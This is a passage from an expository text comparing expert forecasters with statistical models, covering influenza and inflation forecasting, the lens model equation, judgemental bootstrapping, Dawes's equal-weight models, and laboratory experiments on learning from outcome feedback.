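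*Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent comparison for influenza. At a workshop in November 2024, 114 public-health officials and modellers had five minutes to answer each of two questions about the coming season in Pennsylvania. The study compared their answers with those of a model, a smooth curve fitted to the figures from a few past seasons.

One question was about the peak number of people admitted to hospital with influenza. The actual peak was 4,318, more than three times the highest peak of the previous three seasons and well inside the top option, "1,401 or more". Both the experts as a group (5%) and the model (7%) had given that option a low probability. But the experts gave a peak of 200 or fewer a probability of only 3%, compared with the model's 21%.

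The other question asked how likely the H3 type of the virus was to cause most cases. H3 accounted for 40% of cases. Hoyt and colleagues credit the experts with a probability of 25% for this result, against 6% for the model. But the 25% comes from treating an official's answer of "a 40% chance that H3 dominates" as a forecast that H3 would cause 40% to 50% of cases. An official who was certain that H3 would cause 40% of cases should have given it the lowest possible chance of dominating. The experts' apparent win on this question is therefore weak evidence that they forecast better than the model, and the model did very slightly better on the question about hospital admissions.

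### Why experts win some of these contests

The evidence only partly supports the natural expectation that models win where there are many past cases and experts win where there are few. Inflation has a long record, yet experts beat models at forecasting it. Bosse and colleagues cite an earlier study by Farrow and colleagues in which people could outperform models on two American influenza seasons, for which there was also plenty of past data. People did slightly worse than the models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya in the Americas, where the disease was largely unknown, so a shortage of past cases evidently hurts human forecasts too.

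Whether past data still describe the present may matter more. When American inflation became lower and steadier in the mid-1980s, the Livingston survey went from 5% worse than the standard model to 21% better. Ang and colleagues suggest that professionals may have noticed the change quickly, while models estimated from decades of data adjusted slowly. To test this, they re-estimated most of the models using only the latest ten years of data. Some improved, but the surveys still gave the best forecasts of consumer prices. A 2004 study by Campbell, which they cite, found the reverse for economic growth. Surveys beat a simple time-series model before 1985 and did worse than it afterwards, so a change in the economy does not reliably favour experts or models.

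Experts may also have news that has not yet reached the data. Faust and Wright tested this explanation by giving the models the staff's own estimate of the current quarter as a starting point. The models then forecast growth as well as the staff did, which suggests that the staff's advantage was in collecting information, in Meehl's terms. The economist Christopher Sims had suggested that the staff might know more about the present because they reproduce much of the government's method for calculating growth before the official figure comes out, and can allow for a hurricane or a dock strike.

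For inflation, the staff usually remained more accurate about later quarters even when the models started from the staff's forecasts for the next three quarters. Their advantage over the best model, which averaged many small regressions, was small enough to be due to chance. Faust and Wright leave open whether the staff had more information or used it better.

In their 2013 comparison, Faust and Wright took the surveyed experts' estimate of inflation in the current quarter and forecast of it in the long run, and drew a gradual path from one to the other. This simple rule was about as accurate as the experts' full forecasts, so most of what the experts contributed was apparently in these two end points. Similarly, in Meehl's interview study, a crude formula made good use of the judges' ratings.

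That division of labour does not always work. In the British COVID-19 study, some participants forecast only how fast the virus would spread, and a model converted their answers into cases and deaths. The resulting forecasts were as good as the participants' direct ones for cases but worse for deaths.

News also helps to explain the German and Polish results. On 2 November 2020 Germany announced a partial lockdown, and nine days later it tightened the criteria for testing. All the forecasts missed the peak in cases that month, but the crowd adapted fastest, perhaps because its members had read about both changes. Deaths depend heavily on infections that are already in the case counts, so forecasting them mostly means applying the right delay and fatality rate. An explicit model is well suited to that calculation, which people may find hard to do in their heads.

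How well experts do also depends on which models they are compared with. Tetlock's experts narrowly beat random guessing but lost heavily to formal models. The influenza experts were compared with a curve drawn through a few numbers. The COVID-19 crowd was compared with an ensemble of about five models. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which evaluated the hub's first ten weeks, found that its ensemble performed well but did not clearly beat the individual models. A stronger ensemble might have erased the crowd's lead on cases. The inflation studies are the best evidence for experts because they made a much tougher comparison, with a large set of established models and years of forecasts.

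The human forecasts also differed in how many people produced them. Tetlock's discouraging result describes the average individual, but the inflation surveys report the median of many people's forecasts, and a whole staff produces the Federal Reserve's forecast. Combining forecasts lets some individual errors cancel out. Chudik and Martínez García found that even a simple average of the staff's and the private forecasters' figures had a lower error, 1.54, than either alone. Pooling may also explain how the consumers in the Michigan survey, who are not experts, beat the standard model of inflation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because models can be pooled too. When Ang and colleagues combined the models' forecasts in several ways, they found little evidence that the combinations improved on the surveys.

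## Why a simple formula can beat the person who knows more

Sarbin's counsellors knew both numbers in the formula and much more about each student, yet they predicted grades no better than the formula did. They may have given some cues too much weight and others too little. They may also have been inconsistent, judging the same record more favourably on one day than on another. The lens model, a method that grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s, measures how much accuracy a judge loses in each of these ways.

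### The lens model

The method treats the judge's forecasts and the actual outcomes as two things that both depend on the same cues. Suppose a counsellor predicts the grades of 200 students from their test scores and school records. Once the grades are in, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the actual grades from the cues. A regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to a set of figures. The correlation between this sum and the actual grades is Re, the predictability of the outcome.
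2. Fit another regression to the same cues, this time predicting the counsellor's forecasts. The correlation between its predictions and the forecasts is Rs, the consistency of the judge.
3. Correlate the predictions of the two regressions. The result is G, or matching, which is 1 if the counsellor weights the cues in the same proportions as the best formula does.
4. Work out how far each grade and each forecast lies from its regression's prediction, and correlate these leftovers. The result is C.

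C is positive if the counsellor knows something that the regressions don't capture. For example, a student may have taken a night job, which neither cue reflects. If the counsellor hears of it and lowers the forecast, both the forecast and the grade will be lower than the cues imply. C can also be positive if the counsellor has noticed a pattern that a weighted sum can't express, such as a test score that matters more for students with good school records.

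The judge's achievement, meaning the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, is then:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²) × (1 − Rs²))

This equation is exact and follows from how regression works. The regressions split both the grades and the forecasts into a part predicted from the cues and a leftover part. If the grades and forecasts both have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the leftovers have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). The leftovers are uncorrelated with the cues, so they are uncorrelated with both predicted parts. The correlation between forecasts and grades therefore comes only from the correlation between the predicted parts, which gives the first term, and the correlation between the leftovers, which gives the second.

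Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these figures from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006. The papers covered 259 task environments, with an average of 19 judges who each made 88 forecasts. Most were laboratory tasks with novices as judges. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers.) The means in the working paper were:

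| Term | Meaning | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| G | Matching of the judge's weights to the best weights | .81 |
| Re | Predictability of the outcome from the cues | .79 |
| Rs | Consistency of the judge | .80 |
| C | Correlation of what the two regressions leave out | .05 |
| Achievement | Correlation of forecasts with outcomes | .55 |

Putting the first four means into the equation gives .51 for the first term and .02 for the second, a total of .53. This is slightly below the reported .55 because the equation holds for each judge but not for averages. Matching and consistency tended to be high in the same environments, which makes the average of their products larger than the product of their averages. If both are .9 in one task and .7 in another, their products are .81 and .49, which average .65, while the product of their averages is .64. The means also come from slightly different sets of environments,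 since some papers left out a term, and Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero where experimental papers gave no value for it.

A perfectly consistent judge would have an Rs of 1, which removes the second term and raises achievement to G × Re, or .64. Perfect matching with no gain in consistency would raise it to .65. On these averages, judges lose about as much accuracy by applying their weights unevenly as by having the wrong weights. Rs is only a rough measure of consistency, though. A judge who always followed the same rule would still have an Rs below 1 if the rule was too complicated for a weighted sum to reproduce.

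Judges were not more accurate when they had more cues. Mean matching was .88 with two or three cues and .71 with more, while consistency hardly changed. Achievement was .63 with two cues and .51 with more than three. The tasks also differed in other ways, but the result fits the experience of Sarbin's counsellors.

The mean achievement of .55 is probably too high for experts at work, because in most of the environments the judges had practised over a series of trials. Where they had not, the mean was .44. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, which covered 1,032 people and 43 tasks, found a similar average of .42, with a low of .22 in psychology.

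### Replacing judges with models of themselves

If inconsistency makes judges less accurate, a formula that applies a judge's own weights every time might outperform the judge. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* traces this idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, the future US Vice-President, who proposed using linear formulas to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". Researchers usually call the method judgemental bootstrapping, though it is unrelated to the statistical technique called bootstrapping.

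Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, recommended using a model of the judge when nobody has good records of the outcomes. One of his examples was a psychologist at a suicide-prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist can code the cues from each call, such as the caller's sex, education, past attempts and access to a weapon. A regression of the ratings on these cues gives the weights that make up the model. Building it requires no information about what happened to the callers.

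Goldberg tested the method on a task with known outcomes, in which 29 clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only the patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should have been a poor substitute for their judgement.

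The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the actual diagnosis, while the typical model's predictions correlated .31. In 25 of the 29 cases, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it was modelled on. Building the models did not require hundreds of cases. When Goldberg built them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

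The lens model equation shows why the margin was small. A model of the judge has an accuracy of G × Re, so it beats the judge whenever

G × Re × (1 − Rs) > C × √((1 − Re²) × (1 − Rs²))

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains from whatever the model leaves out. For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Re .46, Rs .77 and C .08, so the left side is about .07 and the right side about .05. The psychologists knew something that a weighted sum of the scores could not express, but they lost slightly more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that knowledge.

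Averaging several judges' ratings also removes inconsistency. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated .35 with the diagnosis, which was better than the typical model. A model of this average did slightly worse, at .33, because the random errors had mostly cancelled out, leaving little for a model to correct. But averaging takes more work, because every expert has to judge every case.

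Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that models of judges improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reported three studies in which such models improved companies' production decisions.

A model of the judge also reproduces the judge's mistakes. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They coded nine features of each biopsy and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, so a model of the pathologists would have had no useful weighting to preserve. But a formula fitted to the survival times predicted them modestly from the same nine features, which shows that the pathologists had coded useful information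 but didn't know how to weight it.

### Equal weights and random weights

In 1971 Dawes explained the success of these models much as Goldberg did. He argued that experts follow sound principles but depart from them because of fatigue, headaches, boredom or a run of weak applications, and that a model recovers the principles. Dawes (1972) quoted this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* and said he had been wrong.

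He had asked a research assistant to construct formulas with random weights. The only thing they fixed in advance was the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They built 10,000 such formulas for each task and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the outcome in four comparisons:

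| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges or better. Equal weights did better still, and in three of the four comparisons they beat weights fitted to past outcomes. The evidence is limited, because the two rows on grades concern the same 90 students. The .19 for faculty ratings comes from 23 students, all of whom the admissions committee had already accepted, so the committee's opinions of them varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. But the pattern is the same in every row, and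 it casts doubt on the idea that a model of a judge works by capturing the judge's expertise. Most of the benefit may come from using any reasonable weighted sum consistently.

A small example shows why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose the best possible formula for two cues correlates .50 with the outcome. Any other weighted sum of the same cues will correlate with the outcome by .50 times its own correlation with the best formula. If the best weights are 2 and 1 and the cues are unrelated, the equal-weight sum correlates 3/√10, or .95, with the best formula, so its accuracy is .47. The table gives the accuracy of other wrong weights, depending on how the cues correlate with each other:

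| Best weights | Weights used | Cues correlate .5 | Cues unrelated | Cues correlate −.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | .49 | .47 | .43 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | .46 | .40 | .25 |
| 10 and 1 | 1 and 1 | .45 | .39 | .29 |
| 2 and −1 | 1 and 1 | .25 | .16 | .09 |

Equal weights lose little accuracy when the cues matter to a similar degree and tend to rise together, as test scores and grades usually do. They lose more when one cue matters far more than the others or when some cues tend to fall as others rise. Test scores and grades can move in opposite directions among students a college has already admitted, since those with poor test scores often got in because of good grades. The worst mistake is to get the direction of a cue wrong. Experts seldom do this with familiar cues, which helps to explain why even a crude formula needs someone who knows the subject. Dawes and Bernard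 Corrigan had concluded in an earlier paper that a forecaster needs only to choose the right variables and be able to add.

Cues come in different units, so adding them requires some care. Dawes compares an applicant with a Graduate Record Examination score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would favour the first applicant, since grades would hardly affect the total. The usual solution is to standardise each cue by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the averages were 650 and 3.5 and the standard deviations 75 and 0.25, the first applicant would get 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53 and the second 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20.

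Dawes estimates that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 past cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The grades study had only nine students per cue, and equal weights predicted better. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per cue, and fitted weights predicted much better, with a correlation of .46 compared with .34 for equal weights.

A weighted sum can approximate a rule that isn't a sum. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had set the value by multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding the products. Participants' estimates correlated .84 with the true values on average, and models of the participants reached .89. Adding the three properties gave .97. The approximation works because raising any one property raised the value,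 whatever the other two were. A weighted sum would fail for a cue that is good in moderation and bad in excess, unless someone first recoded the cue.

Critics objected to Dawes's reliance on correlations, which ignore how much worse some mistakes are than others. He replied that a college choosing the best applicants mainly needs to rank them, and that a correlation is a good measure of ranking. This answer is fair for admissions but less convincing for a parole board that wants to know whether a prisoner's risk is 10% or 40%, because an equal-weight score ranks prisoners without giving probabilities. Turning scores into probabilities requires a record of outcomes, such as the one Burgess had.

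### What the judge knows and the model leaves out

In 1972 Dawes wrote that the human judge's only role in such predictions should be to choose which variables to include. Two decades later, he and his colleagues stated that whatever remains of a judgement after subtracting its weighted sum of the cues is unrelated to accuracy, which in the lens model means that C is zero.

For experts, it often isn't. Goldberg found a positive C in six of the seven groups of patients in his study. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the mean C was .03 for novices but .17 for experts. Putting the means for each group into the inequality above gives a rough account of what a model of the judge gains and loses:

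| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy regained by removing inconsistency | .14 | .09 |
| Accuracy lost by leaving out what C reflects | .01 | .06 |
| Model's advantage, calculated from the means | .13 | .02 |
| Model's advantage, as reported | .11 | .01 |

So replacing an expert with a model of that expert brought almost no improvement on average. The expert figures come from only 27 environments, and experts tended to face different tasks from novices, so expertise may not fully explain the difference. Missing values of C, mostly from laboratory experiments, were also set to zero, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, C was higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (.13) than when researchers supplied them (.03). Karelaia and Hogarth think these judges were using information that the researchers' models did not include.

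Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, examined 52 tasks that resembled real decisions, leaving out studies in which the judges received feedback. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 tasks, and their average advantage was .07. By field, the average ranged from zero in medicine and .02 in business to .11 in education and .14 in psychology. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the models and the forecasters were equally accurate.

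These differences between fields are less certain than they look. Nearly all of psychology's .14 advantage comes from one study, in which eight students predicted other people's attitudes and examination marks. Among experts in psychology the advantage was .03. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the field matters. Their results on expertise are just as uncertain. The advantage was larger over novices (.12) than over experts (.03), but in a second analysis of 44 tasks, which corrected for measurement error, it was larger over experts (.22) than over novices (.17).

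How researchers prepare the cues can also decide the result. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, models of their judgements classified 72% correctly, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg then pointed out that a few extreme values distorted several of the ratios. After he rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. Since Goldberg made this correction after seeing Libby's result, it is weaker evidence than a new test would have been. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did better than the officers and both sets of models. Dawes notes that it classified 80% of the firms correctly.

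A formula can include some of what an expert knows beyond the existing cues, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside. Dawes and colleagues recommend testing such observations as additional cues, including impressions as subjective as how much an interviewer likes someone. If an impression predicts the outcome, the formula can use it in every case, weighted by how well it has predicted the outcome in the past.

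## What people learn from outcomes in controlled experiments

A regression estimates the weights of its cues from past outcomes. It is hard to tell from real jobs whether people can do the same in their heads by watching how their forecasts turn out, because nobody knows how well an ideal forecaster would have done. So since the 1950s, psychologists have built artificial tasks in which they choose the rule that determines the outcomes. Holzworth's (1999) *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* lists 315 publications on the subject.

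*Learning in a Probabilistic Environment* (Klayman, 1983) describes a typical trial. A participant sees the values of a few cues, usually with meaningless names, such as A = 4, B = 6 and C = 1, and uses them to predict a quantity, such as the length of a line. The experimenter then shows the actual line, and the next trial begins. This is outcome feedback, because participants find out what happened but not why.

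The outcome is the result of a fixed rule plus a random error, or noise. Suppose the rule is ten times A plus five times B, and C is irrelevant. The cues above then imply a length of 70, but a random error of −8 makes the line 62 long. A participant who had worked out the rule would still be wrong by 8, and could not tell from that trial whether the error came from a mistake in their rule or from chance.

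### Straight and curved relations

In an experiment that Hoffman, Earle and Slovic published in 1981, people predicted outcomes from three cues and did very badly. Random error made up 12% of the variation in outcomes, so someone who knew the rule could have achieved a correlation of .94 (the square root of .88) between predictions and outcomes. Klayman reports that the average participant had reached .21 after 200 trials.

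The Swedish psychologists Brehmer and Kuylenstierna got a much better result in 1978. By Klayman's account, their task had two cues and much more noise, so the highest attainable correlation was .80. After only 60 trials, participants were above .70. (Holzworth's summary of the 1978 paper mentions only tasks with a single cue, so the figures may come from a related experiment.)

The main difference was in the shape of the rules. In the Swedish task, a higher value of either cue always meant a higher outcome, in a straight line. Hoffman and colleagues used this formula:

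outcome = 0.8 sin(x₁) + 0.4 sin(x₂) + 0.2 sin(x₃) + random error

A sine curve rises, falls and rises again, so a higher cue value can mean a higher outcome in one part of the range and a lower one in another. An ordinary linear regression, which fits straight lines, could have trouble with this task too. How much trouble depends on how much of the curve the cue values cover, which Klayman doesn't give. If the three cues are unrelated and their values are spread evenly from zero upwards, the highest correlations a straight-line regression could reach are:

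| Part of the sine curve covered | Highest correlation |
|---|---|
| A quarter of a cycle, rising all the way | .92 |
| Half a cycle, rising and then falling | 0 |
| One full cycle | .73 |
| Two full cycles | .37 |

Klayman mentions the formula as an example of relations that are curved or even change direction, so the first row probably doesn't apply. Depending on the range, the participants' .21 was either far below what a simple regression would have achieved or somewhat above it. A regression that also included the square and cube of each cue could get close to .94 over half a cycle or a full one, but someone has to think of adding those terms, just as the participants had to think of a curve. The experiment shows that people fail to discover such a rule from outcomes alone, but not that any formula would have succeeded.

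On straight-line tasks, the comparison is fairer and the gap is smaller. With two unrelated cues and an attainable correlation of .80, a regression fitted to just 20 trials should reach about .79 on new cases, which is better than people did after 60 trials. In a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, 57 people practised for 200 trials with three cues. Their forecasts correlated about .73 with the outcomes, where .83 was attainable. They ranked the cues correctly but weighted them too evenly, at about .41, .33 and .21, when the best weights were .50, .33 and .17.

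People may do well on straight-line tasks partly because they assume a straight-line rule before they start. Alm and Brehmer found in 1982 that people behaved in much the same way when the outcomes were random as when the cue had a correlation of .40 with them. They suggested that people strongly tend to use straight-line rules whatever the task, and that what looks like learning from a weak cue may just be this habit.

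The habit cannot explain everything. In another 1965 experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, 29 nurses made predictions from three cues whose correct weights were 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Within 20 trials, the nurses' own weights were in the right order. After 100 trials the experimenters reversed the weights and changed nothing else, and the nurses had the new order right by the third block of 20 trials after the reversal. They must have learned it from the outcomes. A regression fitted to all 200 trials would have averaged the old and new rules and given the three cues equal weights. To avoid this, someone would have had to notice the change and discard the early trials.

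### Looking for a rule without exceptions

Brehmer gave the best-known explanation of why people have difficulty learning from outcomes in a 1980 article called "In one word: Not from experience". He argued that people look for a deterministic rule, one that gives the right answer every time. When outcomes contain noise, even the correct rule sometimes fails. People therefore abandon it after a few misses, try others, and often return to ones they have already rejected. In a passage that Klayman quotes, Brehmer wrote that they lack "adequate schemata for handling the probabilistic aspect of the world".

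Participants' own reports support this account. When Alm and Brehmer had 48 students describe the rules they were considering, the students named only a few and often went back to ones they had discarded. In a 1981 experiment by Kuylenstierna and Brehmer, a straight line was the best rule, but the participants did not realise this and tried more complicated rules to account for the random ups and downs.

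Brehmer and Kuylenstierna ran four experiments with 132 students to test whether telling people about the noise in a task improves their forecasts. According to Holzworth's summary, students who knew that the task was probabilistic did not switch to a statistical strategy, and those told to use one did not forecast any better. In the 1981 experiment, instructions and memory aids helped somewhat, but participants still fell short of the best possible performance. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry out a statistical strategy. This explanation is more discouraging than a mistaken belief that a perfect rule exists, because instruction alone would not solve the problem.

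Aiming for high accuracy can make predictions less accurate. In 1989 Earley, Connolly and Ekegren had students predict share prices from three cues. They told some to do their best and gave others a specific, difficult accuracy target. The students with the target tried more strategies and made less accurate predictions, as one would expect if constantly switching between rules contributes to poor predictions.

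Hammond, Summers and Deane concluded in 1973 that outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and even hindered it. Of their 30 students, some saw the outcome after every trial, some received information about how the cues related to the outcome, and some received both. The sample was small, and the task used the same kind of sine formula as Hoffman's, but an experiment in Howson's 1977 dissertation had a similar result. All the participants began with complete instructions about the task, and those who then saw noisy outcomes made worse forecasts than those who got no feedback.

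More information can make forecasts worse if people react to noise. Suppose a participant knows the rule, predicts 70, and sees a line of 62. If the same cues come up again and the participant predicts 66 as a compromise, the forecast is worse, because the rule still implies 70. Noise probably caused the harm, because Howson also found that people who received what Howson called "calculated" feedback, apparently the rule's answer without the random error, did better than those with no feedback.

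Howson also had participants judge their own accuracy. Those who switched from no feedback to noisy outcomes thought they were improving while their forecasts were getting worse.

In an experiment with 160 students by Schmitt, Coyle and Saari, also in 1977, outcome feedback slightly improved the students' matching (how close they came to the right weights) but lowered their consistency. This suggests that the net effect depends on how much a person still has to learn about the weights, and that people who already know the rule are hurt most.

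### Finding the cues

Klayman thought the standard experiments left out an important part of learning from experience. People often come up with rules that combine several cues and have plenty of exceptions. For example, someone might say that a colleague usually stays at home on Fridays, especially in good weather, but comes in more often towards the end of term. Klayman acknowledged that some of these rules may be illusions. But the laboratory tasks also differ from everyday life in ways that make learning harder.

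Many of these experiments use curved relations, whereas straight lines approximate many real relations well. Experimenters tell participants to find "the right rule", and a partly correct rule often earns little, so participants have no reason to keep it and build on it. The sessions last a few hours at most. Above all, the experimenter gives participants all the cues, so they can't improve by finding a new one. Leaving out an important cue usually reduces accuracy more than giving it the wrong weight, so the tasks may exclude the most valuable kind of learning.

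Klayman therefore built a task in which participants had to discover most of the cues. Twelve college students saw geometric figures of different sizes, shapes and patterns on a computer screen. A point moved across the screen in a straight line and might stop if it came close enough to a figure. The students predicted whether and where it would stop. The answer depended on a weighted sum of six cues: the figure's shape and size, how closely the point approached it, whether the point was moving left or right, how far away the point had started, and how near the figure was to the centre of the screen. Klayman had specified only shape and size. The figure's pattern was conspicuous but irrelevant.

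The students spent about ten hours on the task over seven days. In each half-hour learning session, they could place figures wherever they liked, send points past them and take notes. They then made predictions for 16 new screens, saw the results, and earned money according to how close their predictions were. They were told in the instructions that nobody expected them to solve the puzzle exactly.

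Their scores rose gradually until about the sixth day, and the improvement was far too large to be due to chance. Six of the students also wrote down hints each day for an imaginary newcomer, which gave Klayman a record of the cues they used. They improved mainly by adding correct cues, but also by replacing vague cues with better ones. They held few wrong beliefs, and the most common was that the pattern mattered. They wrote hints like "the bigger it is, the sooner it stops", and rarely compared the importance of different cues.

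That is good evidence that people can find cues, but weaker evidence that they can learn from noisy outcomes. The computer added no random error, so a point sent past the same figure in the same way always did the same thing. A student could therefore check an idea by repeating a trial, which a parole board can't do. Most of the learning also happened in sessions where students designed their own trials, and there was no comparison group that only watched. At the end, all the students were still well short of the maximum score.

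Two later studies by Klayman (1988) addressed some of this with 36 students. According to Holzworth's summary, students again used outcomes to discover cues, and did so more effectively when they could design their own experiments. Klayman thought random error might make discovery harder but would not prevent it. Experimenting seems to help less when the cues are already known. Hoffman and colleagues found that control over the sequence of trials made no difference in their sine task. In a 1987 dissertation by Kamouri, people who chose which past cases to look at learned less than people who saw cases in a preset order.

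The meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth gives Klayman some further support. Achievement (the correlation between forecasts and outcomes) rose with practice by .38 in 13 tasks where participants had to find or assess the cues themselves, and by .16 in 125 tasks where experimenters supplied the cues. But the 13 tasks had about twice as many trials, and their much lower starting scores (.22 against .43) left more room for improvement.

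A regression can calculate how much weight to give a cue, but it can't add a cue that nobody has recorded. If people learn mainly by finding cues, their experience may be most useful for deciding which cues to include in a formula. The clinical studies likewise found that people collect information better than they combine it.

### Outcomes, task information and cognitive feedback

Experimenters have tried giving people more than the outcomes. A counsellor who predicts grades could receive three kinds of feedback:

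- Outcome feedback: the student's grade average was 3.1.
- Task information: the school record really deserves twice as much weight as the test score.
- Cognitive feedback: the counsellor has been giving the two cues equal weight.

Karelaia and Hogarth compared performance in the first and last blocks of trials in 138 tasks. After an average of 103 trials, achievement had risen by .18, from .41 to .59. The results by type of feedback were:

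| Feedback | Tasks | Average number of trials | Achievement at the start | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 77 | .33 | .26 |
| Outcome feedback | 99 | 115 | .44 | .15 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 74 | .34 | .21 |
| Task information | 33 | 105 | .23 | .29 |
| Other | 4 | 86 | .37 | .07 |

The rows add up to more than 138, presumably because some experimenters combined several kinds of feedback. People clearly improved in the tasks with outcome feedback. But when Karelaia and Hogarth used regressions to allow for starting level, number of cues and other task features, they found no evidence that outcome feedback contributed to the improvement.

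Both results can be true because people also improved without any feedback. They started at .33 and gained .26, reaching .59, the same level as people with outcome feedback. This shows that forecasts improved with practice. Showing that seeing outcomes helped would require evidence that people who saw them improved more than similar people who did not.

People could improve without feedback for several reasons. With practice, they may apply their own rule more consistently. They may also already know something about the subject. In a 1981 experiment by Hendrix and Dudycha with 150 participants, people given cues with meaningful labels performed very well without feedback or instructions about the cues. Some of the gain may also be a statistical effect, because a group that did badly by chance in its first block will tend to do better later without learning anything.

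However, the absence of a detectable effect is weak evidence that outcomes are useless. Only ten tasks had no feedback, and they came from different experiments with different participants. The regressions also did not distinguish straight-line relations from curved ones. Karelaia and Hogarth report from a 1988 study by Doherty and colleagues that outcomes help in simple tasks. If outcomes do harm in complicated tasks, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

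Task information had a measurable effect, but a more limited one than the table suggests. It raised the product of matching and consistency by about .08 to .12 more than the other features of the tasks would predict. This product measures how well people use the cues, regardless of how predictable the outcome is. Karelaia and Hogarth report no significant effect of task information on achievement itself. The large improvement of .29 in the table is partly due to a low starting point.

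Direct comparisons within experiments give clearer evidence. Newton (1965) had people predict students' grades from four cues. Accuracy improved significantly in the three groups that learned how well each cue predicted grades. Nystedt and Magnusson (1973) had 12 experienced students judge the achievement of 30 others from test results. Knowing how well each test predicted achievement made the judges substantially more accurate, but learning how they had been using the tests did not improve their accuracy further. In a study by Wigton and colleagues (1986), medical students practised diagnosing urinary infections on simulated patients. Those who saw the weight they gave each piece of information next to the correct weight became more accurate than those who learned only whether their diagnoses were right.

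Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed this research in 1989 and found that "cognitive feedback", which they defined broadly enough to include information about the task, improved judgement. The improvement came from the task information rather than from information about how people weighted the cues. This makes sense, since someone who learns that they weight two cues equally still doesn't know whether they should.

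Even task information does not always help. When Schmitt and colleagues used highly correlated cues, students who received no task information matched the best weights more closely than students who received it. Statistical weights are hard to interpret when cues are correlated, because the weight of one cue depends on which others are in the formula.

Task information, unlike outcome feedback, also spares the counsellor from having to work out the correct weights. Someone else has already derived them from a record of outcomes or, in the laboratory, set them. The counsellor then has to remember the weights and apply them consistently, which a formula could do directly. So the benefit of task information shows that people can use a statistical result more than it shows that they can learn from experience.

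People may not need to know the exact weight of each cue. In a 1981 experiment by Adelman with 60 students, feedback that included information about the task worked better than outcome feedback when the cues had meaningless names, but outcome feedback worked just as well when the names correctly suggested how the cues were related to the outcome. Most experts know what their cues are and have a fair idea of whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, so experiments with cues called A, B and C probably underestimate how much experts can learn from outcomes.

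*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) reports three experiments on what makes extra feedback useful. Earlier researchers had found that it often helped when the cues were quantities, but did nothing or did harm when the cues were categories, such as the presence or absence of a symptom. In the new experiments it helped with categories too, provided that it let people work out the direction of each cue. People then seemed to add up the cues in a simple way, much as Dawes's equal-weight formulas do, even though the true rule was not a simple sum.

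Another option is to give people a summary of past outcomes, so they don't have to remember each case. Sniezek and Reeves tested this in 1986 with 64 students who each made 150 predictions from a single cue. Some of the time, the students could also see the average past outcome for the cue value in front of them, much as a parole board could look up a score in Burgess's table. This made their predictions much more accurate. According to Holzworth's summary, the students used the average as a starting point rather than as their forecast, and their predictions were scattered around it.

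## Why experience on the job teaches less than it seems

Participants in the laboratory experiments made a definite forecast and saw the outcome a moment later. But to learn from a result, parole officers and political analysts must find out what happened, match it to a forecast definite enough to be right or wrong, remember that forecast as they made it, and change their minds. Failing at any of these steps can prevent learning, which may help explain why Grove and colleagues found that experienced clinicians trailed the formulas by about as much as novices did.

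### Outcomes that nobody sees

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people trust their own judgement so much when research keeps finding it inaccurate. They traced this confidence to the successes and failures people experience and how much each one matters to them. But people's decisions often determine which outcomes they can see.

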